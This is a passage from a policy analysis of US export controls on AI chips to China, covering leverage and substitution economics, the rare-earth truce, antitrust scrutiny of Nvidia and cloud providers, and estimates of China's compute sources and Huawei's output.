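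Neither Huang nor David Sacks, his best-known ally in Washington, wants unrestricted chip sales. Huang told Congress that national security must set the boundaries. Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto czar, has insisted that Nvidia should be free to sell Chinese companies all but its latest generation of chips, according to Woodhouse's critical account of his views, *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*.

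It is hard to choose which chip to sell to China, because a chip clearly better than Huawei's, as it must be to keep customers from switching, also gives them much more computing power than they could get at home. Huang said in December 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips, as The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025) reports. Nvidia's proposed B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips, would have been more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip, according to a think-tank estimate in The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. The White House blocked it in November 2025.

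### Why buyers who expect a cut-off invest

Clayton and colleagues use the term "anti-coercion policy" for what a country does to make foreign threats less costly. Suppose, for example, that a Chinese cloud company would lose $10 billion if its American chips stopped arriving. For $2 billion it could adapt its software to domestic chips and avoid $8 billion of that loss. The investment is worthwhile if the company thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent. A company that put the chance at 5 per cent would stay with Nvidia, but such a low estimate became hard to justify after the United States tightened its controls in 2022 and 2023 and blocked the H20 in April 2025.

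Each company that adapts to Huawei's chips can also lower the cost for the next, because it finds faults in the software and trains engineers who can later work elsewhere. If the cost fell to $1 billion, a 12.5 per cent chance of a cut-off would be enough to justify adapting.

Clayton and colleagues argue that such economies of scale give a dominant supplier its power, because everyone's use of one network leaves the alternatives small and poor. The process can run in reverse. They find that when several countries protect themselves separately, the world economy becomes inefficiently fragmented. Their work explains how leverage over chips could wear away but doesn't estimate how fast.

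Their latest version adds that a dominant country can benefit from committing to limit coercion, since other countries are then more willing to join its network. For chips, the United States would have to convince buyers that it would cut them off only under narrow and predictable conditions. It is probably too late to convince China. Buyers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf or Europe might still be persuaded, but the short life of the AI Diffusion Rule and the new licence requirement for five countries won't reassure them much.

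A complete ban also uses up the threat of a cutoff, because a supplier that has already stopped selling can't threaten to stop, however much the buyer would once have conceded to prevent it. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to essentially zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). (IDC's figure of 55 per cent of the cards shipped in China covers the whole of 2025, so the zero presumably describes new sales late in the year.) The United States can still offer to lift the ban, but that offer is worth something only while China wants the chips.

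### How long the leverage lasts

The elasticity of substitution in Clayton and colleagues' formula depends on how long the buyer has to adjust. In the first year of a ban, Chinese factories can't add much capacity and most developers' code still runs on CUDA. Ten years later, both may have changed. If the elasticity rose from 2 to 5 over that time, losing suppliers with 90 per cent of the market would raise the buyer's costs to 1.8 times their original level instead of 10 times, even if the suppliers' share stayed the same.

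Both sides can accept this and still disagree about policy, because they care about different periods. A control that works for five years may be enough if the most consequential AI systems arrive in that time. If the competition lasts for decades, a policy that delays Huawei's customers for five years and leaves Huawei stronger afterwards looks much worse.

Export policy can also treat chips and chipmaking equipment differently. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that equipment controls were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). A government could follow both Rubio's advice and Huang's by selling finished chips while withholding the machines used to make them. Huawei would lose customers to Nvidia, and its manufacturer, SMIC, would struggle to expand. The January 2026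 licence rule for the H200 moved American policy in this direction.

The case for selling chips while withholding machines is better than its critics allow, but Huang's logic applies to machines too. A ban on ASML's equipment gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market, just as a ban on Nvidia's chips gives one to Huawei. The main difference is time, since lithography took decades to develop and a chip designer can produce a new model in a year or two. If the United States sells China chips while trying to stop it from making its own, Chinese officials also have good reason to expect that the sales will stop some day.

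### The reply from supporters of strict controls

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that sales create dependence. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote in January 2026, in a post quoted by The Korea Times. He thinks China is determined to build its own industry whatever the United States does, that this will take many years, and that selling chips in the meantime only helps it. (Both men have a commercial interest: Nvidia earns money from chip sales, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.)

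China chose self-sufficiency before the 2022 controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and the following year its Made in China 2025 plan made semiconductors a priority. But a government plan doesn't oblige private companies to buy worse chips, and Nvidia's 95 per cent share suggests that most of them didn't. The Decoder dates the effort to reduce reliance on Nvidia in particular to the first sanctions in 2022. The controls probably didn't create Beijing's ambition, but they gave Chinese companies their own reason to go along with it.

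Amodei's point about the meantime depends on whether Chinese factories can sell everything they make. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips a year and domestic factories can produce only 1 million. If Nvidia sells them another million, the domestic makers still sell their whole output, and the supply of chips in China doubles. Competition from Nvidia may force Huawei to lower its prices, but it otherwise achieves little "revenue denial." Now suppose domestic factories can produce all 3 million. Each Nvidia sale then replaces a domestic one, and China's total supply hardly changes. So the case for withholding chips is strongest while they are scarce in China, and it weakens as Chinese production grows.

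Huang has weakened his own case. In May 2026 he said that China "obviously has all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. If that were true, American sales would add little to Chinese capacity, but they would also give the United States very little leverage. His claim is hard to reconcile with the applications American companies had filed to export 3.4 million chips, even if some of those orders were speculative. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China got two fifths of its AI compute through the cloud loophole that the November 2026 rule was meant to close, which also suggests unmet demand in China.

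A threat can influence a buyer without being carried out, so supporters of strict controls go too far when they also say that leverage is worthless if nobody ever uses it. But a threat to stop selling chips is weaker than it sounds, because the chips already delivered keep working. A Chinese company that had bought 100,000 H200s could keep training models for years after a cut-off, and would lose only the ability to replace chips or add more. By contrast, a bank that loses access to a payment network is affected the same day. Preserving leverage over Chinese developers is therefore a better argument for renting them chips than for selling them chips, because a cloud provider can suspend a customer at any time.

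### What each side predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about events that outsiders can observe.

| What to watch | If denial creates rivals | If China would have built its own anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers after controls tighten | Sales and investment rise faster than before | Growth follows earlier plans and the supply of machines and memory |
| Chinese buyers when the United States allows sales | They buy American, and domestic makers lose orders | Beijing limits purchases, or domestic makers still sell all they produce |
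| Chinese chips abroad | Huawei wins foreign customers within a few years | Few exports while demand at home is unmet |
| Chinese developers' software | Stays on CUDA where Nvidia can sell | Moves to domestic platforms even where Nvidia can sell |

The first prediction is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe how Huawei would have grown without the controls. There is already some evidence on the second. According to The Korea Times, Nvidia said in an August 2026 filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products for which Nvidia had American licences. That counts against the idea that sales in 2026 would have kept China dependent. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in 2022, because the controls themselves may have made Beijing so wary.

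### China's minerals and the affiliates rule

China has also used its own chokepoints. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a move many observers saw as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

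The next exchange began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued its affiliates rule. American restrictions on listed companies had not automatically covered their subsidiaries, so a listed company could order through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Their stakes were added together, so a company was covered if two listed companies each owned 25 per cent of it.

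Ten days later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export a product from any country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. For a $25,000 AI chip, that would be $25. A company would also need permission if it had used Chinese technology to mine or process the rare earths, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. These rules closely resemble the American foreign direct product rule. The timing suggests that China was responding to the affiliates rule, but doesn't prove it, since tariffs were also in dispute.

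Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. He and Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule, and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions in return, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

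BIS suspended its rule until 9 November 2026 and set it to return automatically the next day. The agency estimated in its Federal Register notice (2025) that the suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications over the year. That number is small, but it excludes sales that exporters would have abandoned without applying.

#### Bargaining when both sides can retaliate

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) has a simple model of such a dispute. Let *Lᵢ* be the political pressure that a trade crisis creates in the threatened country, and *Lⱼ* the pressure in the country making the threat. If the crisis continues, each side bears its own pressure. If they settle, the pressure ends and the threatened country makes a concession worth *x*. It gains *Lᵢ − x* from settling, and the other side gains *Lⱼ + x*. The model uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks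 the *x* that makes the product of these gains as large as possible:

x = ½(Lᵢ − Lⱼ).

Suppose a chip ban creates 10 units of pressure in China and 4 in the United States, where companies lose sales. China would make a concession worth 3. If it retaliated by withholding rare earths and American pressure rose to 10, the concession would fall to zero. China could get the same result by making enough of its own chips to reduce its pressure to 4. Retaliation works much faster, which may be why Beijing has done both. In the model, a public willing to put up with some shortages can also lower the pressure on its government to give in.

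The Busan truce looks roughly like the case where *x* is zero, because each side suspended a measure without giving it up. But the American measure was supposed to protect national security, and the United States suspended it in exchange for access to minerals. Beijing could reasonably conclude that other chip controls are negotiable too.

#### From one extension to the next

On 24 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last until 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). In November BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date, and China extended the suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth controls to match. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that the rule will return unchanged unless BIS acts again.

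The American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, days before China's suspension of its gallium ban was due to expire. On 24 November China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, although it could have retaliated by letting it expire. This may mean that Beijing didn't consider the rule worth a mineral dispute, or that it preferred to wait for Xi's planned meeting with Trump in December. China still requires general export licences for these minerals and bans their export to American military users. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, so the truce may not last beyond January.

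China's leverage could wear away too. Akimitsu finds that for every mineral with reported reserves, refining is more concentrated than the deposits. Gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so other countries could produce it if they built the plants and accepted a higher price. American officials have been urging other governments to rely less on Chinese minerals, as the theory predicts a threatened buyer would. But China could still use its position as leverage almost two years after the first ban, so a chokepoint can remain useful for quite a while after its owner starts using it.

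### Chatham House on chips as a bargaining chip

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, also doubts that chip controls will keep their value, but for reasons largely unrelated to Huawei's revenue. It argues that smuggling is widespread, that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, and that countries benefit from using AI as well as from building the best model. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors despite limited access to chips.

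The argument about algorithms is weaker than it looks. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a company with ten times as many chips can use it too and still train a much larger model. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. DeepSeek shows that a company can do impressive work within such limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are unimportant.

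Chatham House's criticism of American policy is more convincing. It argues that the swings from Biden's Diffusion Rule to Trump's looser controls, and Congress's attempts to tighten them again, leave allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan unable to plan. The Dutch complaint about giving up machine sales while Washington approves chip sales fits this account.

Chatham House would keep export controls but add other measures: compute thresholds for training, identity checks on cloud customers, and limits on who can query advanced models and at what scale. Evading all of these would be harder than smuggling chips. But the query limits would not affect models like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The other measures rely heavily on cloud providers, and Chatham House acknowledges that American and Chinese companies dominate AI infrastructure, so the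 controls would last only as long as Washington or Beijing wanted them to. It therefore urges like-minded countries to spread their digital infrastructure among themselves, so that no single actor controls every layer.

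## The case against building governance on dominant firms

A government that relies on a few companies to withhold chips and identify users has a reason to keep those companies dominant. Some researchers regard the companies' control over compute as one of the main dangers of AI, and would rather reduce it than build policy on it.

### Control over who can build AI

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, published an early version of this argument. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and West, 2023) argues that concentration affects who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits from it. A start-up that wanted to train a model usually needed a deal with a large cloud company, such as one for computing credits. OpenAI added a for-profit arm partly because it needed compute, and that need later led to Microsoft's $10 billion investment.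 Universities were even further behind, and the largest model built at one used about 1 per cent as much compute as the largest in industry.

Cloud companies also have a reason to favour research that needs many chips, because they have already paid for the data centres. Vipra and West borrow the computer scientist Sara Hooker's term "hardware lottery" for the way a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware. This influence is hard to prove for any particular method. Large models also won because they worked, and cloud companies would save a great deal of money if smaller ones worked just as well.

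Vipra and West don't expect public spending to solve the problem. An early plan for the National AI Research Resource, which was meant to give American academics access to compute, would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies. Vipra and West are also wary of some compute governance proposals and criticise supporters of export controls who focus on existential risk while ignoring more immediate harms.

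Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek explained why the market tends towards a few firms in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). Training a model is a large cost that a developer pays once, while each answer the model gives costs little. If training costs *F*, each answer costs *c* and the model gives *q* answers, the average cost of an answer is

F/q + c.

Vipra and West estimate that GPT-4 probably cost more than $100 million to train. A cost of $100 million adds 10 cents to each answer if the model gives 1 billion answers, but only a tenth of a cent if it gives 100 billion. A small competitor with an equally good model would have to charge more or lose money. The leading developer can also spread the cost over several markets, because it can use one model to write code, draft letters and answer customers' questions.

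No single firm dominates the market for models yet. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, equivalent to a market of between eight and nine equal-sized providers. But several of the actual providers rent their chips from the same few cloud companies, and the index does not measure this shared dependence.

Korinek and Vipra want competition authorities to keep the market open to new entrants and to stop a leading developer from extending its dominance into the products that others build on its model. They also want regulators to set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, because competition may not discipline the leading developers enough.

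AI Now would go further and separate the cloud, chip and model businesses. Google would be most affected, because it designs chips, rents them out and trains its own models on them. Vipra and West also make proposals on labour policy and on data minimisation, which limits how much data companies collect.

### How market power becomes political power

High profits give a dominant company both the money to influence policy and a reason to spend it. Suppose a licensing decision determines whether Nvidia can sell $10 billion worth of chips. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, $7.5 billion is at stake, so a $100 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of approval by 1.3 percentage points. A competitor with the same margin and $500 million in sales at stake would need to raise the chance by 27 points. The economist Luigi Zingales, whose work Akimitsu cites, argues that the process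 is self-reinforcing, since companies can use political influence to protect the market power that funded it.

Officials who need a company's help have another reason to avoid a dispute with it. Prosecutors investigating chip smuggling have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. A company in a dispute with the government would still have to obey subpoenas, but it might stop volunteering information. If there were several large chip sellers, prosecutors would depend less on any one of them.

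Recent events show how much a president can care about one company. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 over his relationship with the founder of Megaspeed. Trump pressed for Huang's return, and the board reinstated him later that month. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that administration officials spent a weekend planning his return and offered the company assurances. Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'* reports that Trump also wrote that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls.

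It is less clear that this attachment has made regulators timid. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*, Trump was once tempted to break Nvidia up. His White House blocked the B30A, and the Justice Department has continued an antitrust investigation of Nvidia that began under Biden. But Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, has criticised the department for not pressing Nvidia harder over smuggling.

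Huang's friendship with Trump also makes it hard to say how much of this comes from Nvidia's market position. Trump might have helped a friend who ran a smaller company, but he could hardly have argued that the whole economy depended on that company.

### Countries that had no part in the rules

Most countries neither make AI chips nor host many of them. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2024), by researchers connected with the Oxford Internet Institute, maps where large cloud companies offer AI chips. It divides the world into three groups: a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips in public clouds. In 2025 the Oxford researchers found AI data centres in just over 30 countries, about one in six.

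A country without such data centres can't inspect the place where developers train the models its citizens use, and it has no operators it can require to check their customers. Having a data centre gives it only partial control, because the operator may be American and the chips almost certainly come from a company subject to American export rules. In November 2026, for example, BIS put a licence requirement on Malaysia's chip imports.

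Experts from industry, universities and government raised a similar objection at a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025. They were concerned that the cost of entry and export controls together exclude smaller economies from shaping AI, according to *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026). They suggested funding open-source hardware and balancing local resilience with international cooperation. One workshop can't show how widespread these views are, and open-source chip designs would still need a factory to produce them.

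Breaking up dominant American companies would do little to answer this objection. If ten American firms shared Nvidia's sales, Malaysia could choose among ten sellers, but the US government would still decide whether they could sell to it. Smaller countries would gain more from a say in the rules or from having suppliers under several governments, though such suppliers would weaken American export controls.

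### Why compute suits competition law

Competition authorities are interested in compute for some of the same reasons as supporters of compute governance. Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argue in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that regulators can observe and remedy market power in compute more easily than in data or talent. Regulators can count chips and data centres, and researchers understand fairly well how more compute improves a model. A dataset's value depends on how unusual and recent it is and whether people consented to its use, so two companies' data are hard to compare.

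Remedies are also more practical for compute than for engineers or data. If an authority orders a company to transfer engineers to a competitor, the engineers can resign. If it orders the company to share data, it may violate the privacy of the people in the dataset. But a new owner can take over a data centre or rent part of it to competitors.

This argument fits cloud companies better than Nvidia. Customers stay with Nvidia in large part because of CUDA and the experience people have with it, and neither is easy to count or transfer. An authority could also easily measure the wrong market. The article, for example, gives Intel 62 per cent of graphics processors and Nvidia 20 per cent, probably because it counts the graphics built into ordinary computers.

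Belfield and Hua point out another conflict, between cooperation on security and competition. Chipmakers might agree on common security features for AI chips, which could help governments monitor large training runs. But a badly designed agreement could keep out new companies that couldn't meet the standard, and competition law might treat it as collusion. Cloud companies would run a similar risk if they agreed among themselves to refuse certain customers. A government can avoid much of this problem by setting the requirement itself, as BIS has done for customer checks.

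### The cases against Nvidia and the cloud companies

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that US and European regulators are investigating the risk of monopoly in important parts of the AI industry. The broadest known investigation of Nvidia is the US Justice Department's. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether the company has put pressure on customers, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). The department has not sued and may never do so.

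In 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its engineers instead of buying the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that Justice Department officials are examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid an antitrust review. NDTV reports that officials have also asked whether Nvidia offered customers more AI chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. While chips are scarce, such an offer could persuade customers to buy products from Nvidia that they would otherwise buy elsewhere.

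The department is also asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Officials want to know whether Nvidia could use it against competitors. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip companies.

American regulators have not gone as far in scrutinizing the cloud business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust with the Justice Department, opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024 that included its cloud business. In 2025, the FTC also published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and model developers, including how they affect access to computing power.

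In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on large platforms designated as "gatekeepers". Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* describes the Commission's preliminary finding, reached in June 2026, that both should be gatekeepers. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports that Amazon Web Services has about 30 per cent of the European cloud market and Azure about 25 per cent, and that a final decision is expected within weeks.

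Microsoft and Amazon would have six months after designation to comply with interoperability requirements and with limits on locking in customers and favouring their own services, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. Amazon replies that the European market is competitive and that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers interoperability.

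France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its investigation of Nvidia was nearly finished. It must now decide whether to issue formal objections or close the case, according to Boursorama's *L'enquête de l'Autorité française de la concurrence sur Nvidia*. Nvidia could respond to any objections before a final decision.

Competition law and export controls can require opposite things of the same company, as China's case against Nvidia shows. China's regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from supplying them with many of its chips. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the antimonopoly law, gave few details, and continued its investigation. After the Busan truce, the White House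 said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, so a competition case can also serve as leverage in a tariff dispute.

### What the remedies would do to compute governance

Competition remedies would affect export licensing, customer checks and reporting quite differently. The likely effects of four possible remedies are below.

| Remedy | Export licensing | Customer checks | Reporting of large training runs |
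|---|---|---|---|
| Split Nvidia into competing chip designers | Same legal reach, but more sales records to combine | A data centre refused by one seller could try another | Little change |
| Make CUDA software run well on competitors' chips | Weaker, because buyers who are cut off can switch more easily | Little change | Little change |
| Separate cloud companies from model developers | Little change | Wider, because in-house developers become customers | A separate provider could help confirm developers' reports |
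| Make it easier to switch cloud providers | Little change | Harder, because customers can move or divide their work | Same duty on developers, but each provider may see less of a run |

Opening up CUDA creates the sharpest conflict. It would help AMD's customers and start-ups that want to avoid Nvidia, which makes it an attractive remedy for a competition authority. But unless the remedy somehow excluded Chinese chips, it would also help Huawei's customers, and an American cut-off would then hurt them less.

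Separating cloud and model businesses could make governance easier. If Google's model business had to rent computing power from an independent cloud company, officials could compare that company's contracts and bills with the developer's reports. The AI Now proposal would help the government monitor one of the largest developers, even though its main purpose is to reduce market power.

A duty to treat customers equally would be harder to reconcile with customer checks. Authorities have long imposed such duties on owners of essential infrastructure, and Vipra and West suggest learning from those cases. But Nvidia needs some freedom to refuse a buyer whose ownership looks suspicious. If the duty allowed refusals for security reasons, Nvidia could use that exception to refuse a small cloud company because it also bought AMD's chips. Officials would have to check some of these refusals themselves,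 which would require the expertise they now get from Nvidia.

### Would more sellers serve doubtful customers?

One reply to the critics is that chip companies competing hard for sales would be less careful about whom they sell to. Suppose an order would bring in $20 million in profit, but the chips might end up in China and prompt tighter controls, at an expected cost to the industry of $100 million. A seller with 90 per cent of the market would bear about $90 million of that cost and refuse the order, while a seller with 10 per cent would bear about $10 million and still gain by accepting it.

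The example leaves out fines and prison sentences, which can deter a small seller too. It also assumes that a dominant seller would respond to the risk of tighter controls by refusing the order, when it could lobby against the controls instead. Competition to serve doubtful customers can also come from server makers and resellers, which already compete for orders however few companies design the chips.

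More competition among American chip designers would also leave governments' control over fabrication intact, as the earlier analysis by layer showed.

Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach many of the most concentrated steps in the supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands. That is true of ASML and gallium, but competition authorities can still reach Nvidia and the American companies that own most AI compute, which are the parts of the industry that matter most for tracing chips and checking customers.

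### Relying on resilience

Some critics would rely less on restricting access to AI and more on making society more resilient to its misuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say that "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, becomes harder to enforce as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper. They also think it makes society more fragile, because it leaves everyone dependent on a few companies and on models that may share the same weaknesses.

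Narayanan and Kapoor would put many defences at the point where someone tries to cause harm. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, it is hard to tell from the request whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look at the sender, the links and the number of recipients. They also recommend early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws in their own code. Most of these measures would work regardless of how many companies made or owned AI chips.

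Resilience protects more fully against fraud than against misuse that could kill many people before anyone responded. Defences also take time to build, and hospitals and water companies often replace old systems slowly. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposed in 2025 that governments use "adaptation buffers", the periods between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Chip restrictions might lengthen these periods in some countries, but they would be of little use if nobody strengthened defences in the meantime.

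A government that preferred resilience could drop much of its control over chip sales and still want reports on large training runs. Defenders need to know what new models can do, and the largest runs are a reasonable place to look for capabilities that others will soon have. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. Requiring developers to report could provide that information without depending on a dominant chip seller, although officials would still need a way to find unreported runs.

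## How fast buyers who are cut off find other suppliers

Chinese companies cut off from American AI chips have so far mostly found other ways to use them. They moved more of their AI training to rented chips abroad within months of losing access to Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Replacing American chips with Chinese ones is taking years, and roughly two thirds of the compute they can use still comes from chips designed in the United States, more than four years after the first broad controls.

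### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, adds up the AI chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented abroad. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or a seventh of the 20 million that leading designers had sold worldwide.

| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share |
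|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. About 86 per cent of it comes from chips that the two companies designed for China after October 2022, such as the H800 and H20. Chinese buyers therefore hardly needed other suppliers for the first two and a half years of the controls, because their existing ones kept redesigning their products. The smuggling figure is much less certain, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000.

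Rented compute is the hardest to count. ChinaTalk estimated it from tender documents and news reports about particular data centres, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom. The top of the range is all the compute that cloud companies could have had left to rent out. Cloud providers don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers, so nobody outside the industry can narrow the range much.

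Two other figures provide a rough check on the total. Another ChinaTalk writer estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need for their known workloads and also got about 2.8 million, but he admits to a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the Chinese government claims 1.59 million petaFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only half as many if they counted 8-bit operations.

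The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, has a newer and larger estimate. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites its forecast that remote access could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, gives the underlying quantities as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (22 per cent) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027 (32 per cent). The institute counts the same four sources as ChinaTalk, but neither press account gives an error range or explains how it measured the rented part. The forecast was made before the November 2026 rule on remote access, so the 2027 figure is best read as what would have happened without that rule.

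ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* has since lowered the estimate of the rented share from more than a third in April to about a fifth. The drop can't be due to Chinese companies renting less, because by ChinaTalk's count, sites in Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ChinaTalk now puts rented capacity in large clusters at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a national total near 6 million. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress therefore roughly agree on how much compute China rents but disagree on how much other compute it has.

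Rented chips matter more than their overall share suggests. By ChinaTalk's count, they make up a third of China's compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the kind a developer needs to train a leading model.

Renting also grew quickly. Techzine cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, had steadily increased their training at foreign sites since the United States restricted the H20. A company can lease chips already installed in a data centre much faster than a chip designer can find memory, foundry capacity and developers who will rewrite their code.

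Replacing the rented chips would be slower. ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the November rule stops would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half of the rented compute would mean a delay of five or six months. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

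### What Chinese chipmakers produce

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. The 2026 chips have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million H100s for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's output is therefore a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

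The other Chinese designers add many chips but not much compute. In ChinaTalk's April count, Huawei had supplied 1.25 million chips since early 2024, equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. Nine smaller companies had shipped nearly 1.2 million chips, equivalent to about 204,000 H100s. Of these, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head had shipped the most, with 470,000 chips equivalent to 70,500 H100s, while Cambricon's 170,000 chips were equivalent to about 44,000.

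Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI divides the 2026 total according to where the memory comes from.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

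A third of the chips use imported memory, and only a sixth use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Many of the 910C's processors also reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei grew in 2025 and 2026 partly by using up stockpiled parts.

### Lithography, yield and memory

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It prints fine features by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at about half of TSMC's density through 2030, because Chinese-made machines that could close the gap probably won't arrive before then.

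A designer can make up for low density with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but large dies fail more often. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* with no defect is

Y = e^(−DA).

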